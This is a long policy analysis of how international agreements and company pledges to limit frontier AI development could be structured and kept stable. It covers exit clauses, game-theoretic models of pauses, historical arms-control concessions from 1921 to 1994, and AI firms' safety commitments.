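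States without nuclear weapons thereby permanently gave up the leverage of threatening to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. They can still complain at its review conferences, but *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, reports that the last three ended without consensus, though SWP does not think this will destroy the treaty. Pretorius and Sauer (2022), in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, discuss withdrawal as another way to press for disarmament. Leaving is a much more drastic threat than declining to renew, because a state that leaves also loses the treaty's protection against its neighbors' nuclear ambitions.

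States can also hedge with an *escape clause*, which lets a party temporarily suspend a duty without leaving the agreement. An AI treaty might let a government exceed the compute cap for 90 days to respond to a major cyberattack. Using the clause has to carry a penalty heavy enough to discourage false emergencies, but lighter than the consequences of breaking the treaty. For instance, the government might have to accept a cap below the normal one for the following 180 days.

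### An exit plan for a treaty on frontier AI

Finke surveyed exit provisions in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. The table shows several of them.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice a party must give | Who has withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
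| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| START, on strategic nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
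| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |

None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but other parties may dispute its reasons. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003, and many states still don't recognize the withdrawal.

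Under most proposals, a limit on AI would be relaxed once developers can proceed safely, so an agreement needs conditions for relaxing the limit as well as a way for unhappy members to leave. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: whether they track the real danger accurately, leave governments enough sovereignty, are easy to verify, and have worked in earlier agreements.

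No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without serious AI incidents is also fairly easy to check. But someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and a good record under the limit would be weak evidence that lifting it is safe. Finke rates progress in safety research and in society's preparedness as the most accurate condition, but experts don't yet agree on how much progress would be enough.

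Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limit would last five years, and during that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

This plan favors whichever party most wants to end the limit, because that party could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension, and wait for the limit to expire. If the limit instead remained until the parties agreed to lift it, the most cautious party could keep it by refusing to agree. Parties bargaining over the initial terms would therefore have good reason to fight about what happens if later talks fail.

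Finke would also let a party leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that buys enough chips to match the largest training run the treaty allows and begins to build a data center. The fastest such project took around four months, so a member that gave notice at once could be free of the limit by the time the data center was ready. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analyzed in 2010.

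The right notice period depends on how much warning the parties would have of an outsider's attempt to build frontier AI. If they tracked chips worldwide, they would have more warning and could accept a longer period. If data centers became quicker to build, even four months might be too long. The notice period also has to protect the remaining members, because a party planning to leave could buy chips and power during those months and start racing on the first day it was allowed to. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include an exit clause.

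### Why a long pause becomes harder to enforce

Some proposals go further than a compute cap. Plan A of the AI Futures Project, for example, would have the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rivals would voluntarily keep such a pause if either could secretly resume work.

In Gan's model, one country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means picking up methods the leader developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

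A simplified version of the model shows why this helps a leader that stops. Suppose the follower starts 100 points behind. At first, it closes about 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so the follower closes only 10 points a month when half the gap is left, and only about 3.4 near the end. The leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead.

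If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that this power doubles every six months, which makes the follower's own research twice as fast each year. A secret program therefore catches up faster if it starts late in the pause. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started after two years.

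The leader has to discover the program and restart its own before then. In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 units if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If the other does, the race resumes and the country that cheated gets 1. To make cheating unattractive, the chance of discovering it in time must be at least 32 percent.

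When there is less time to respond, reaching that 32 percent requires more intensive monitoring. Each country has to pay for the monitoring, so the pause becomes less attractive even if nobody cheats.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Payoff from the pause after that cost | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 1 |
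| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 1 |

The two payoffs are equal at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the necessary monitoring. Inspectors also have to detect breaches faster as the pause goes on. Ten months is fast enough for a breach at the beginning of the pause, but too slow for one that begins in month 12.

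The 18.9-month figure changes greatly when Gan varies the assumptions one at a time, and it is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after a breach is found | 10.9 |
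| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, and no diffusion | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and they reflect milder risks than the rest of the model. With the higher risks used elsewhere, the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe. It could not credibly threaten to respond until month 6.1, and the pause would be sustainable only from then until month 10.4.

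Gan also assumes that a follower gains something important just by passing the paused leader, but in the main example the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level of AI first. Gan further assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that monitoring costs only money, whereas real inspections may also reveal secrets. The 32 percent standard is enough to deter a country that makes Gan's calculation, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

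The conclusion that time to respond shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from growing computing power rather than from the payoffs. If a treaty also froze each country's stock of chips, the time to respond would no longer shrink as the pause went on. It would also be longer from the start, since even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 in Gan's model. But the freeze would make the pause more expensive for chipmakers and for companies that want computing power for ordinary services.

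### How much the first defector gains

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, a report on safeguards built into AI chips, take a simpler approach to stability. They give the value 1 to an agreement that both sides keep. If one side breaks it, both race, and the first to defect has a better chance of winning. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

*value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning* is less than 1.

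If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent, though a 33 percent risk of catastrophe would raise it to about 75 percent.

These numbers probably make agreements look slightly too stable. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes a race less frightening. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the first example would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

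The same calculation applies to joining. In the first example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.08 from a race. It would refuse an equal agreement worth 1, but the other side could persuade it to join by offering terms worth 8 percent more.

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two ways of binding states. In one, chips report what they are doing, and any state can abandon the agreement as soon as it sees another cheating. In the other, chips block forbidden computations, and changing the rules requires approval from all or most of the parties. The second binds each state more tightly but could be less stable, because a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could race ahead while its rivals' chips still held them back.

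Being able to leave quickly deters cheating because it reduces the first defector's head start. But an agreement based only on reporting could collapse overnight, with large amounts of unrestricted computing power ready for use. Tighter restrictions would be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present.

### Easy exit and the value of an early promise

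When one party commits before the other, an easy exit limits what the first party can lose, but it also makes the promise less valuable to the party it is meant to persuade. A company's own policy is an extreme case, because the company can rewrite it at any time, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

Suppose A pauses its largest training runs, which moves 2 units from A to B each month. A is willing to lose up to 8 units if B does nothing, so it wants to be able to resume after four months. B could respond by admitting inspectors, but it would permanently lose 12 units because of what they would learn. B will admit them only if it can count on at least six months of restraint from A, so no fixed period suits both blocs.

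They can solve this by making A's right to leave depend on what B does. A promises to wait three months for a response, after which it can resume with one month's notice. If B admits the inspectors, A must instead give 12 months' notice for as long as B complies. A loses at most 8 units if B does nothing, while B can count on restraint worth 24 units if it responds. A will accept the longer notice period if it values the inspections enough.

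An exit clause can release a party only from future restraint and can't undo irreversible concessions the party has already made. Exchanging such concessions in small steps is therefore useful even when every party is free to leave.

Letting a pause expire may also harm A's reputation less than withdrawing from it. If A announces at the start that its pause will end on June 30 unless B responds, it can resume in July without breaking its word. But B has to believe that A will resume, and if A has a habit of extending its pauses, B can safely wait.

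These arrangements don't remove the risk that a third developer catches up. If A leaves the agreement for that reason, B will have revealed its secrets and lost A's restraint through no fault of its own. B could ask A to share that risk by admitting inspectors too, at the same time, so that neither bloc is the only one to have revealed something it can't take back.

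## Early concessions in arms control, 1921 to 1994

Governments have often had to decide whether to give up ships, tests or warheads before they knew what a rival would do in return. Seven well-documented cases from 1921 to 1994 can be compared by what the first mover gave up, whether it could reverse the concession, what it knew about the other side's reservation point, what it got in return, and how long the result lasted.

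### The offer to scrap battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. On November 12, 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships that each country should destroy. Under his plan (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*), no country would start a new battleship or battle cruiser for ten years. The United States would scrap 15 unfinished ones, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and 15 older battleships. The Spectator (1921) put the total to be scrapped by the three countries at 66 ships.

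| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships to scrap | 30 | 19 | 17 |
| Ships to keep | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Later limit on total tonnage | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |

Hughes's offer was a conditional pledge, although it sounded like a huge unilateral sacrifice. He scrapped nothing in advance, made the offer depend on the other powers accepting the plan, and told the conference that no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone. The unfinished ships stayed in the yards during the negotiations, so the United States could still complete them if the talks failed, and that prospect made the others want a deal.

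Hughes could not undo the disclosure of his terms, but he gained a good deal from it. The US National Security Agency's *United States Cryptologic History* describes how he kept the plan secret until his speech, so that the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour, had to work out his country's policy while he waited to reply. The conference then negotiated over changes to the American figures.

The main dispute was over Japan's share. Hughes proposed 60 percent of the American tonnage, and Japan's naval planners wanted 70. With the American limit at 500,000 tons, the difference was 50,000 tons, less than two ships of the largest size the plan allowed, but naval officers in both countries thought it might decide a war. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a U.S. State Department cable to Tokyo, Hughes argued that the United States had not picked a ratio for Japan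 but had proposed, as a principle, that every country stop where it was, and that Japan's existing strength was nearer 50 percent.

Hughes also had help from a secret codebreaking bureau in New York, run by Herbert Yardley. On December 2 the bureau decoded instructions that Tokyo had sent its delegation four days earlier, allowing the delegates to accept 60 percent if pressed. NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* concludes that Hughes then had only to keep pressing, and Japan gave in about a week later.

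The agency's other history expresses more doubt that the cable decided the outcome. Britain and the United States both wanted the 60 percent ratio and were in a strong position to get it, and the *New York Times* had already guessed where Japan would settle. Hughes had called the ratio "essential" in his cable to Tokyo before Yardley's bureau decoded anything about the fallback. The intelligence probably made it less risky to hold firm, but it can't explain why he first took that position.

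In the version of the decoded cable that Yardley later published, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 65 percent first. They were to accept 60 only while seeking, in return, a guarantee that the Americans would not strengthen their Pacific defenses.

### What Japan obtained in return

The head of the Japanese delegation, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, had already raised the subject. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of a 1936 State Department meeting, reproduces parts of the conference minutes. On December 2, 1921, Kato asked Hughes and Balfour to help him justify 60 percent to the Japanese public. He suggested it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would do the same on several of its own islands.

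Hughes refused to discuss limits on Pacific fortifications separately. He would consider them only if Japan accepted the naval plan and a wider treaty on the Pacific, and if the limits applied to all parties to that treaty. The final agreement froze fortifications in Guam and the Philippines but left out Hawaii.

Kato also wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping. In mid-December, Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported that the Americans had agreed. The United States then kept two more of its new ships, Britain gained the right to build two, and everyone's tonnage limits rose by 5 percent. These adjustments let Japan keep the *Mutsu* without changing the ratio.

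It is harder to judge how much the United States gave up in the Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes was right to expect Congress to refuse money for big bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. The United States therefore gave up little it would otherwise have had by promising not to build them, but the promise left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. In the meeting that Pell recorded, a general described the Philippines as indefensible anyway. The diplomat Norman Davis, however, thought the United States had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific in return for a promise of political stability, and had got extreme instability instead.

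These views are compatible. A government can give up little by making a concession, because its legislature would never have funded the alternative, and the concession can still be very valuable to the recipient. But the freeze also committed later governments, whose legislatures might have funded the alternative.

The Washington Naval Treaty took effect in August 1923, when the parties deposited their ratifications, according to the U.S. State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave at the end of 1936, the earliest date the treaty allowed, so the treaty lasted 13 years. Saito, the Japanese ambassador, explained in a note to the US government (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*) that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system.

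The deal may have helped to shorten that period, because Japanese admirals resented the 60 percent ratio and tried to offset it with other ships. But a treaty that gave Japan 70 percent might not have survived either. By the mid-1930s, nationalist officers wanted a larger empire, and in 1936 rebellious soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had resisted higher military spending. The United States also built less than the treaty allowed. NSA estimates that the real ratio between the British, American and Japanese navies shifted almost to 5:4:3, because Britain and Japan kept building while the United States was unwilling to pay for enough new ships.

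Tying the concession on fortifications to the rest of the agreement protected the United States when the agreement ended. In 1936 Britain proposed keeping the freeze on fortifications as a separate treaty. The officials at Pell's meeting decided against it, partly because Japan would have kept an American concession without giving anything in return.

Before the London Naval Conference of 1930, British Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald accepted many of President Hoover's demands because he wanted American support for wider disarmament. These included scrapping many British ships and letting the United States build more heavy cruisers than Britain. NSA credits these concessions with making the conference possible, but also finds that they left Britain in a weak bargaining position. Japan's negotiators instead waited for others to make offers and then tried to improve them. Britain was decoding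 every other delegation's cables and learned from them that Japan's civilian leaders would accept a compromise. This reassured the British but did not restore the leverage MacDonald had given up.

### Three halts to nuclear testing

Governments halted nuclear tests as an early concession three times between 1958 and 1985. These halts are useful for comparison because a government can reverse one by testing again, although it cannot recover the lost time.

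In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the West did too. It had just finished a series of tests, while the United States was about to begin one. The Americans went ahead, and the Soviets resumed testing in September. President Eisenhower had offered in August to stop for a year once talks on a permanent ban began on October 31. The Soviets tested twice more at the start of November and then stopped as well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then tested no nuclear weapons for almost three years.

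The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had halted nuclear testing without signing a treaty or agreeing to inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

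On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. It set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest ever, and must have been preparing for some time. The United States tested underground within about two weeks of the first explosion, but did not begin its next series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that the country should never again accept a moratorium without inspections.

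Moscow cited the French tests, while historians have also stressed the Berlin crisis and the Soviet military's wish to catch up. These explanations are hard to separate, since each would have made Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more willing to test. The halt brought three years of restraint, but the side that complied fell behind the side that had prepared to resume testing.

Negotiators in the talks also misjudged a reservation point. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. Conversations between American and Soviet officials had led him to believe that Kennedy would accept about that number. Kennedy replied that his negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, but Khrushchev, who had persuaded his colleagues to admit inspectors at all, felt tricked and did not raise his offer. Nobody found out whether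 a number such as five would have satisfied both sides.

The second halt came on June 10, 1963, when Kennedy promised in a speech at American University that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He was giving up little, because the last American series in the atmosphere had ended the previous November and he could cancel the promise if anyone else tested. On July 2 Khrushchev accepted a treaty that would ban tests everywhere except underground, which removed the dispute over inspections. Negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and finished in ten days. The treaty took effect that October and remains in force.

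The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" and saw it as support for the idea behind Osgood's plan, that small unilateral steps can reduce tension. Other accounts give more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had frightened both governments, and to the Soviet Union's quarrel with China. Khrushchev had agreed to receive Western negotiators before Kennedy gave his speech, and Britain and the United States had already proposed a similar treaty in 1962, so Moscow knew that they would accept these terms. The speech may have made agreement easier, but agreement was probably already possible without it.

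Kennedy also had to satisfy his own military and the Senate. He promised them an energetic program of underground tests, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty took effect. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout far more than it slowed the development of weapons.

The third halt did not lead the other side to stop testing. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests on August 6, 1985, and invited the United States to join, but President Reagan refused. His officials argued that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, that a ban would be hard to verify, and that the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months.

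There was little hidden information in this case, because Washington openly said that it did not want a ban. It is therefore doubtful that Gorbachev's testing halt could have led to a deal. He did get cooperation from Americans outside the government. In 1986 the Soviets let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up seismic instruments near their main test site. This helped to show that foreigners could monitor tests from inside the country. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that such scientists influenced Soviet policy. If so, counting only matching concessions understates the effects of the halt.

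Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to nuclear tests in October 1991, and in 1992 the US Congress passed a law requiring a pause in American tests, against President George H. W. Bush's wishes. The United States had responded differently to two similar Soviet concessions within seven years. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and many more members of Congress thought the country could do without new tests. This change in American interests explains the different response better than any improvement in how Gorbachev made the offer.

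### Giving up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and committed the United States to destroying its stocks and limiting its research to defense, whatever other countries did. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. The government destroyed the stocks over the next few years and converted production plants and laboratories to civilian use. It could have rebuilt the weapons program, since its scientists still knew how, but that would have taken time and been hard to defend in public.

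Nixon did not expect to lose much by giving up biological weapons. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and the military value of germs was uncertain because they act slowly and are hard to control. His advisers also worried that American research would make cheap weapons of mass destruction available to poorer states. By this reasoning, the United States was better off without biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

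The Soviet Union still responded, at least formally. It had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The parties signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. US officials doubted that inspectors could reliably distinguish weapons research from medicine, and thought the weapons mattered too little for cheating to change the military balance.

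Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their program. In the 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

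Signing the Biological Weapons Convention did not hurt a country that meant to break it, so the Soviet signature was poor evidence of Soviet intentions. Kydd's model describes this problem. Inspections might have been more informative, though the same fermenter can make either vaccine or anthrax.

Researchers disagree about why the Soviets cheated. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff suggested that American intelligence may have contributed by feeding Moscow false information that the United States was still running a secret program. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet program, give more importance to Soviet scientists who persuaded the leadership that new methods in molecular biology had military uses. Soviet officials may also have assumed that no rival would give up such weapons voluntarily, in which case even an honest concession would have looked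 like a trick and failed to reassure them.

The Soviets already had a biological weapons program in 1969 and might have expanded it without Nixon's concession, so it is too simple to say that they exploited it. His decision also had lasting effects on other countries, because it made possible a convention that gave their governments a legal reason to condemn these weapons.

### The withdrawals of 1991

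On September 27, 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from around the world. It would destroy all of its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its land-based short-range missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He also took some long-range weapons off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for it to agree.

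Gorbachev answered eight days later with a comparable list. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, and to remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships. Yeltsin added further promises for Russia in January 1992. Governments normally need years to negotiate cuts on this scale.

Bush's officials had chosen this approach because they thought a treaty would take too long. Soviet hardliners had tried to seize power in August, the Soviet republics were breaking away, and thousands of warheads sat in places that Moscow might soon no longer control. The American weapons had also lost much of their purpose. A nuclear artillery shell based in Germany could reach few targets outside Germany and its newly friendly neighbors. The United States therefore gave up weapons it no longer wanted to help the Soviets secure warheads that worried both governments.

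It is hard to tell how much Gorbachev was reciprocating, because he had his own reasons to bring warheads back to Russia and might have done so without Bush's announcement. The speed and similar contents of his reply suggest that the announcement at least affected what he promised and when. It also gave him a way to defend the withdrawals at home, since both countries were making them.

Some of the steps were reversible, since a navy can put a stored warhead back on a ship, but neither side could get back a warhead it had dismantled. The promises included no inspections, so nobody outside Russia could confirm that it had destroyed everything it said it would. American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its word, and it still has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States. Most of the withdrawals have nevertheless held for more than three decades without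 a treaty.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and thousands of short-range ones on its territory. Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch the long-range missiles. Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain full control of the warheads and then maintain them.

Ukraine made its first concession in July 1990, before it was independent, when its parliament declared that the country intended to have no nuclear weapons. By May 1992, Ukraine had let Russia remove all the short-range warheads. President Leonid Kravchuk had suspended the shipments that March because he wanted proof that Russia would destroy the weapons, but he let the shipments resume without firm guarantees of Ukraine's security.

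Ukrainian politicians then bargained harder over the weapons that remained. In November 1993 parliament attached conditions to an arms reduction treaty and claimed that the treaty covered only 42 percent of the warheads. This gave Kravchuk a reason to ask for better terms. In January 1994 he signed an agreement with President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin under which Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations, and the United States would provide aid.

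That exchange went in steps, so each country could have stopped if the other failed to deliver. In the first ten months, Ukraine had to send at least 200 warheads, while Russia delivered fuel containing 100 tons of uranium. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

The security promises did not have this protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American officials offered "assurances" but refused to give "guarantees" because they did not want to be obliged to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukraine could not respond by taking its warheads back.

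People have disagreed since before the transfer about whether Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter Russia. The historian Mariana Budjeryn has shown how difficult it would have been to keep them. Ukraine did not have full control of the weapons, its economy was collapsing, and the United States and Russia were both determined to remove them. If Ukraine had refused, it might have lost Western recognition and aid, or provoked Russia into acting earlier.

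On her account, Ukraine's outside option was much worse than one would assume from the number of warheads. Ukraine may have got most of what was available in 1994 and still received too little protection in return for warheads it could never recover. Its own concession was complete once the last warhead had left, but Russia had to keep its promise every year after that.

### The seven cases compared

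| First move | Could the giver take it back? | Known about the other side's limit | What came in return | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States offers to scrap ships, 1921 | Yes, until the others agreed | Japan's fallback ratio, during the talks | Similar cuts and a 60 percent ratio | 13 years |
| Soviet and Western halts to nuclear tests, 1958 | Yes, though not the lost time | Little about how many inspections Moscow would allow | A matching halt, without inspections | Almost 3 years |
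| United States halts atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Moscow had already agreed to talks | A partial test ban | Still in force |
| Soviet Union halts all tests, 1985 | Yes, though not the lost time | Washington openly opposed a ban | Nothing from the US government, but help with monitoring from private scientists | 19 months |
| United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Only by rebuilding | Little about Soviet plans | A convention that the Soviets secretly broke | Convention still in force |
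| United States withdraws short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | In part | Both sides feared losing control of warheads | Similar withdrawals, without inspections | Mostly still in place |
| Ukraine gives up warheads, 1990–96 | No | Moscow and Washington insisted on removal | Fuel, aid and assurances | 19 years for the promise on borders |

Concessions that were harder to reverse did not reliably bring better returns. Ukraine made the least reversible concession and received a promise that was not kept. Kennedy could have withdrawn his concession at any time, yet the resulting treaty has lasted more than 60 years. The other side's interests seem to have mattered more, since the quick agreements of 1963 and 1991 came when both governments already wanted roughly the same thing.

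### How far the comparison with AI goes

Seven cases can support only modest conclusions. Five of the first moves, all except those of 1969 and 1985, brought a substantial return for at least some years. The cases are not a random sample, because historians write about famous successes and dramatic failures, and a government that quietly held back a weapon and got no response may have left little trace. Even in a random sample, five successes in seven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent.

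The cases also don't show what would have happened without the first move. Gorbachev might have withdrawn his warheads and Japan might have accepted 60 percent anyway. The repeated halts to testing allow a limited comparison, because the same kind of move had different results, but the political situation also changed each time.

Another difference is ownership. Hughes could offer to scrap battleships because the US government owned them. The most capable AI systems belong to private companies, whose investors, customers and employees may object to a limit. A government can bind these companies by law, but it has to pass and enforce that law before it can deliver what it has promised abroad. A company can act at once, but it can restrain only itself.

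Private interests played some part in arms control. Companies built many of the warships, and three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the failed naval conference at Geneva in 1927. He later sued them for more money and claimed credit for preventing an agreement. The shipbuilders depended on government orders, whereas AI companies can sell to millions of customers.

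Deleting an AI model is harder to verify than sinking a battleship, because nobody can easily prove that the company has not kept a copy, and a copy would undo the deletion. Destroying chips would be more like scrapping ships, and pausing a training run would be more like halting nuclear tests. The breakdown of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 is a warning for such a pause, since one side can prepare to resume while both appear to be holding back.

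That warning is more serious for frontier AI because countries may have less time to respond to a violation. A battleship took years to build, so a country that discovered a violation had time to respond. A company can build a frontier data center in months, and changing an existing model may take much less time.

The hardest problem is deciding what to count. Biological weapons resemble AI most closely in this respect, because the same equipment and knowledge have peaceful and dangerous uses. They are also the case in which cheating stayed hidden longest. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, which is one reason the 1963 treaty could do without inspections. An AI system's dangerous abilities may appear only under the right tests, and they may grow without any visible change in the hardware.

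Even the negotiators of 1921 had trouble measuring naval strength, although battleships are easy to count. They used the tonnage of capital ships, and the competition moved to cruisers. Harding and Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft because builders could readily adapt some types of commercial plane for naval use. Twenty years later, Japanese aircraft attacked the American battleships at Pearl Harbor. A cap on training compute could leave a similar gap if developers found ways to make models more dangerous without using more training compute.

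## Pledges by AI companies and what rivals did in return

AI companies can restrain themselves without a treaty, and some have. The table lists their main steps toward restraint up to early December 2026, but not the times they loosened earlier promises.

| Date | Move | Did it depend on rivals? | Could the company undo it? | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Companies in Seoul promise to set limits on risk | No | Yes | 16 signed together, and others joined later |
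| Summer 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic each pause some training | No | Yes, but not the lost time | Each acted after its own incidents |
| September 12, 2026 | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators | No | Yes, but not what evaluators learned | OpenAI promised the same |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | No | Yes, but not the lost time | Anthropic delayed a training run two months later, citing its own standards |
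| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | They signed together | Yes, since it has no legal force | All six made the same promise |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic reveals that it has delayed its next model | No | Yes, but not the lost time | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

### How companies loosened their promises

At the Seoul summit, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those levels, it would not develop or deploy the model, whatever its competitors did. But each company set its own limits and judged its own compliance.

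Anthropic and OpenAI already had rules of this kind. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework the same year. Under it, the company would stop developing any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models*.

Even numerical pledges were hard for outsiders to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that research, later claimed that the company had not kept its pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 percent for safety. Safety covers much more than the original research, and only OpenAI could see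 how it allocated its computing power.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had put a similar provision in a footnote to its policy in October 2024.

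The argument for such clauses is that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, one company's extra safeguards prevent little harm. The argument against them is that they let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, and two careful companies are both at 8. Neither can cite the other as a reason to weaken its safeguards, but if a third developer releases a dangerous system with safeguards rated 3, both could drop to 4.

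In its clause, OpenAI reserved the right to do less if others did less. Unlike the European Union in its climate offer, the company did not offer extra restraint in return for a rival's.

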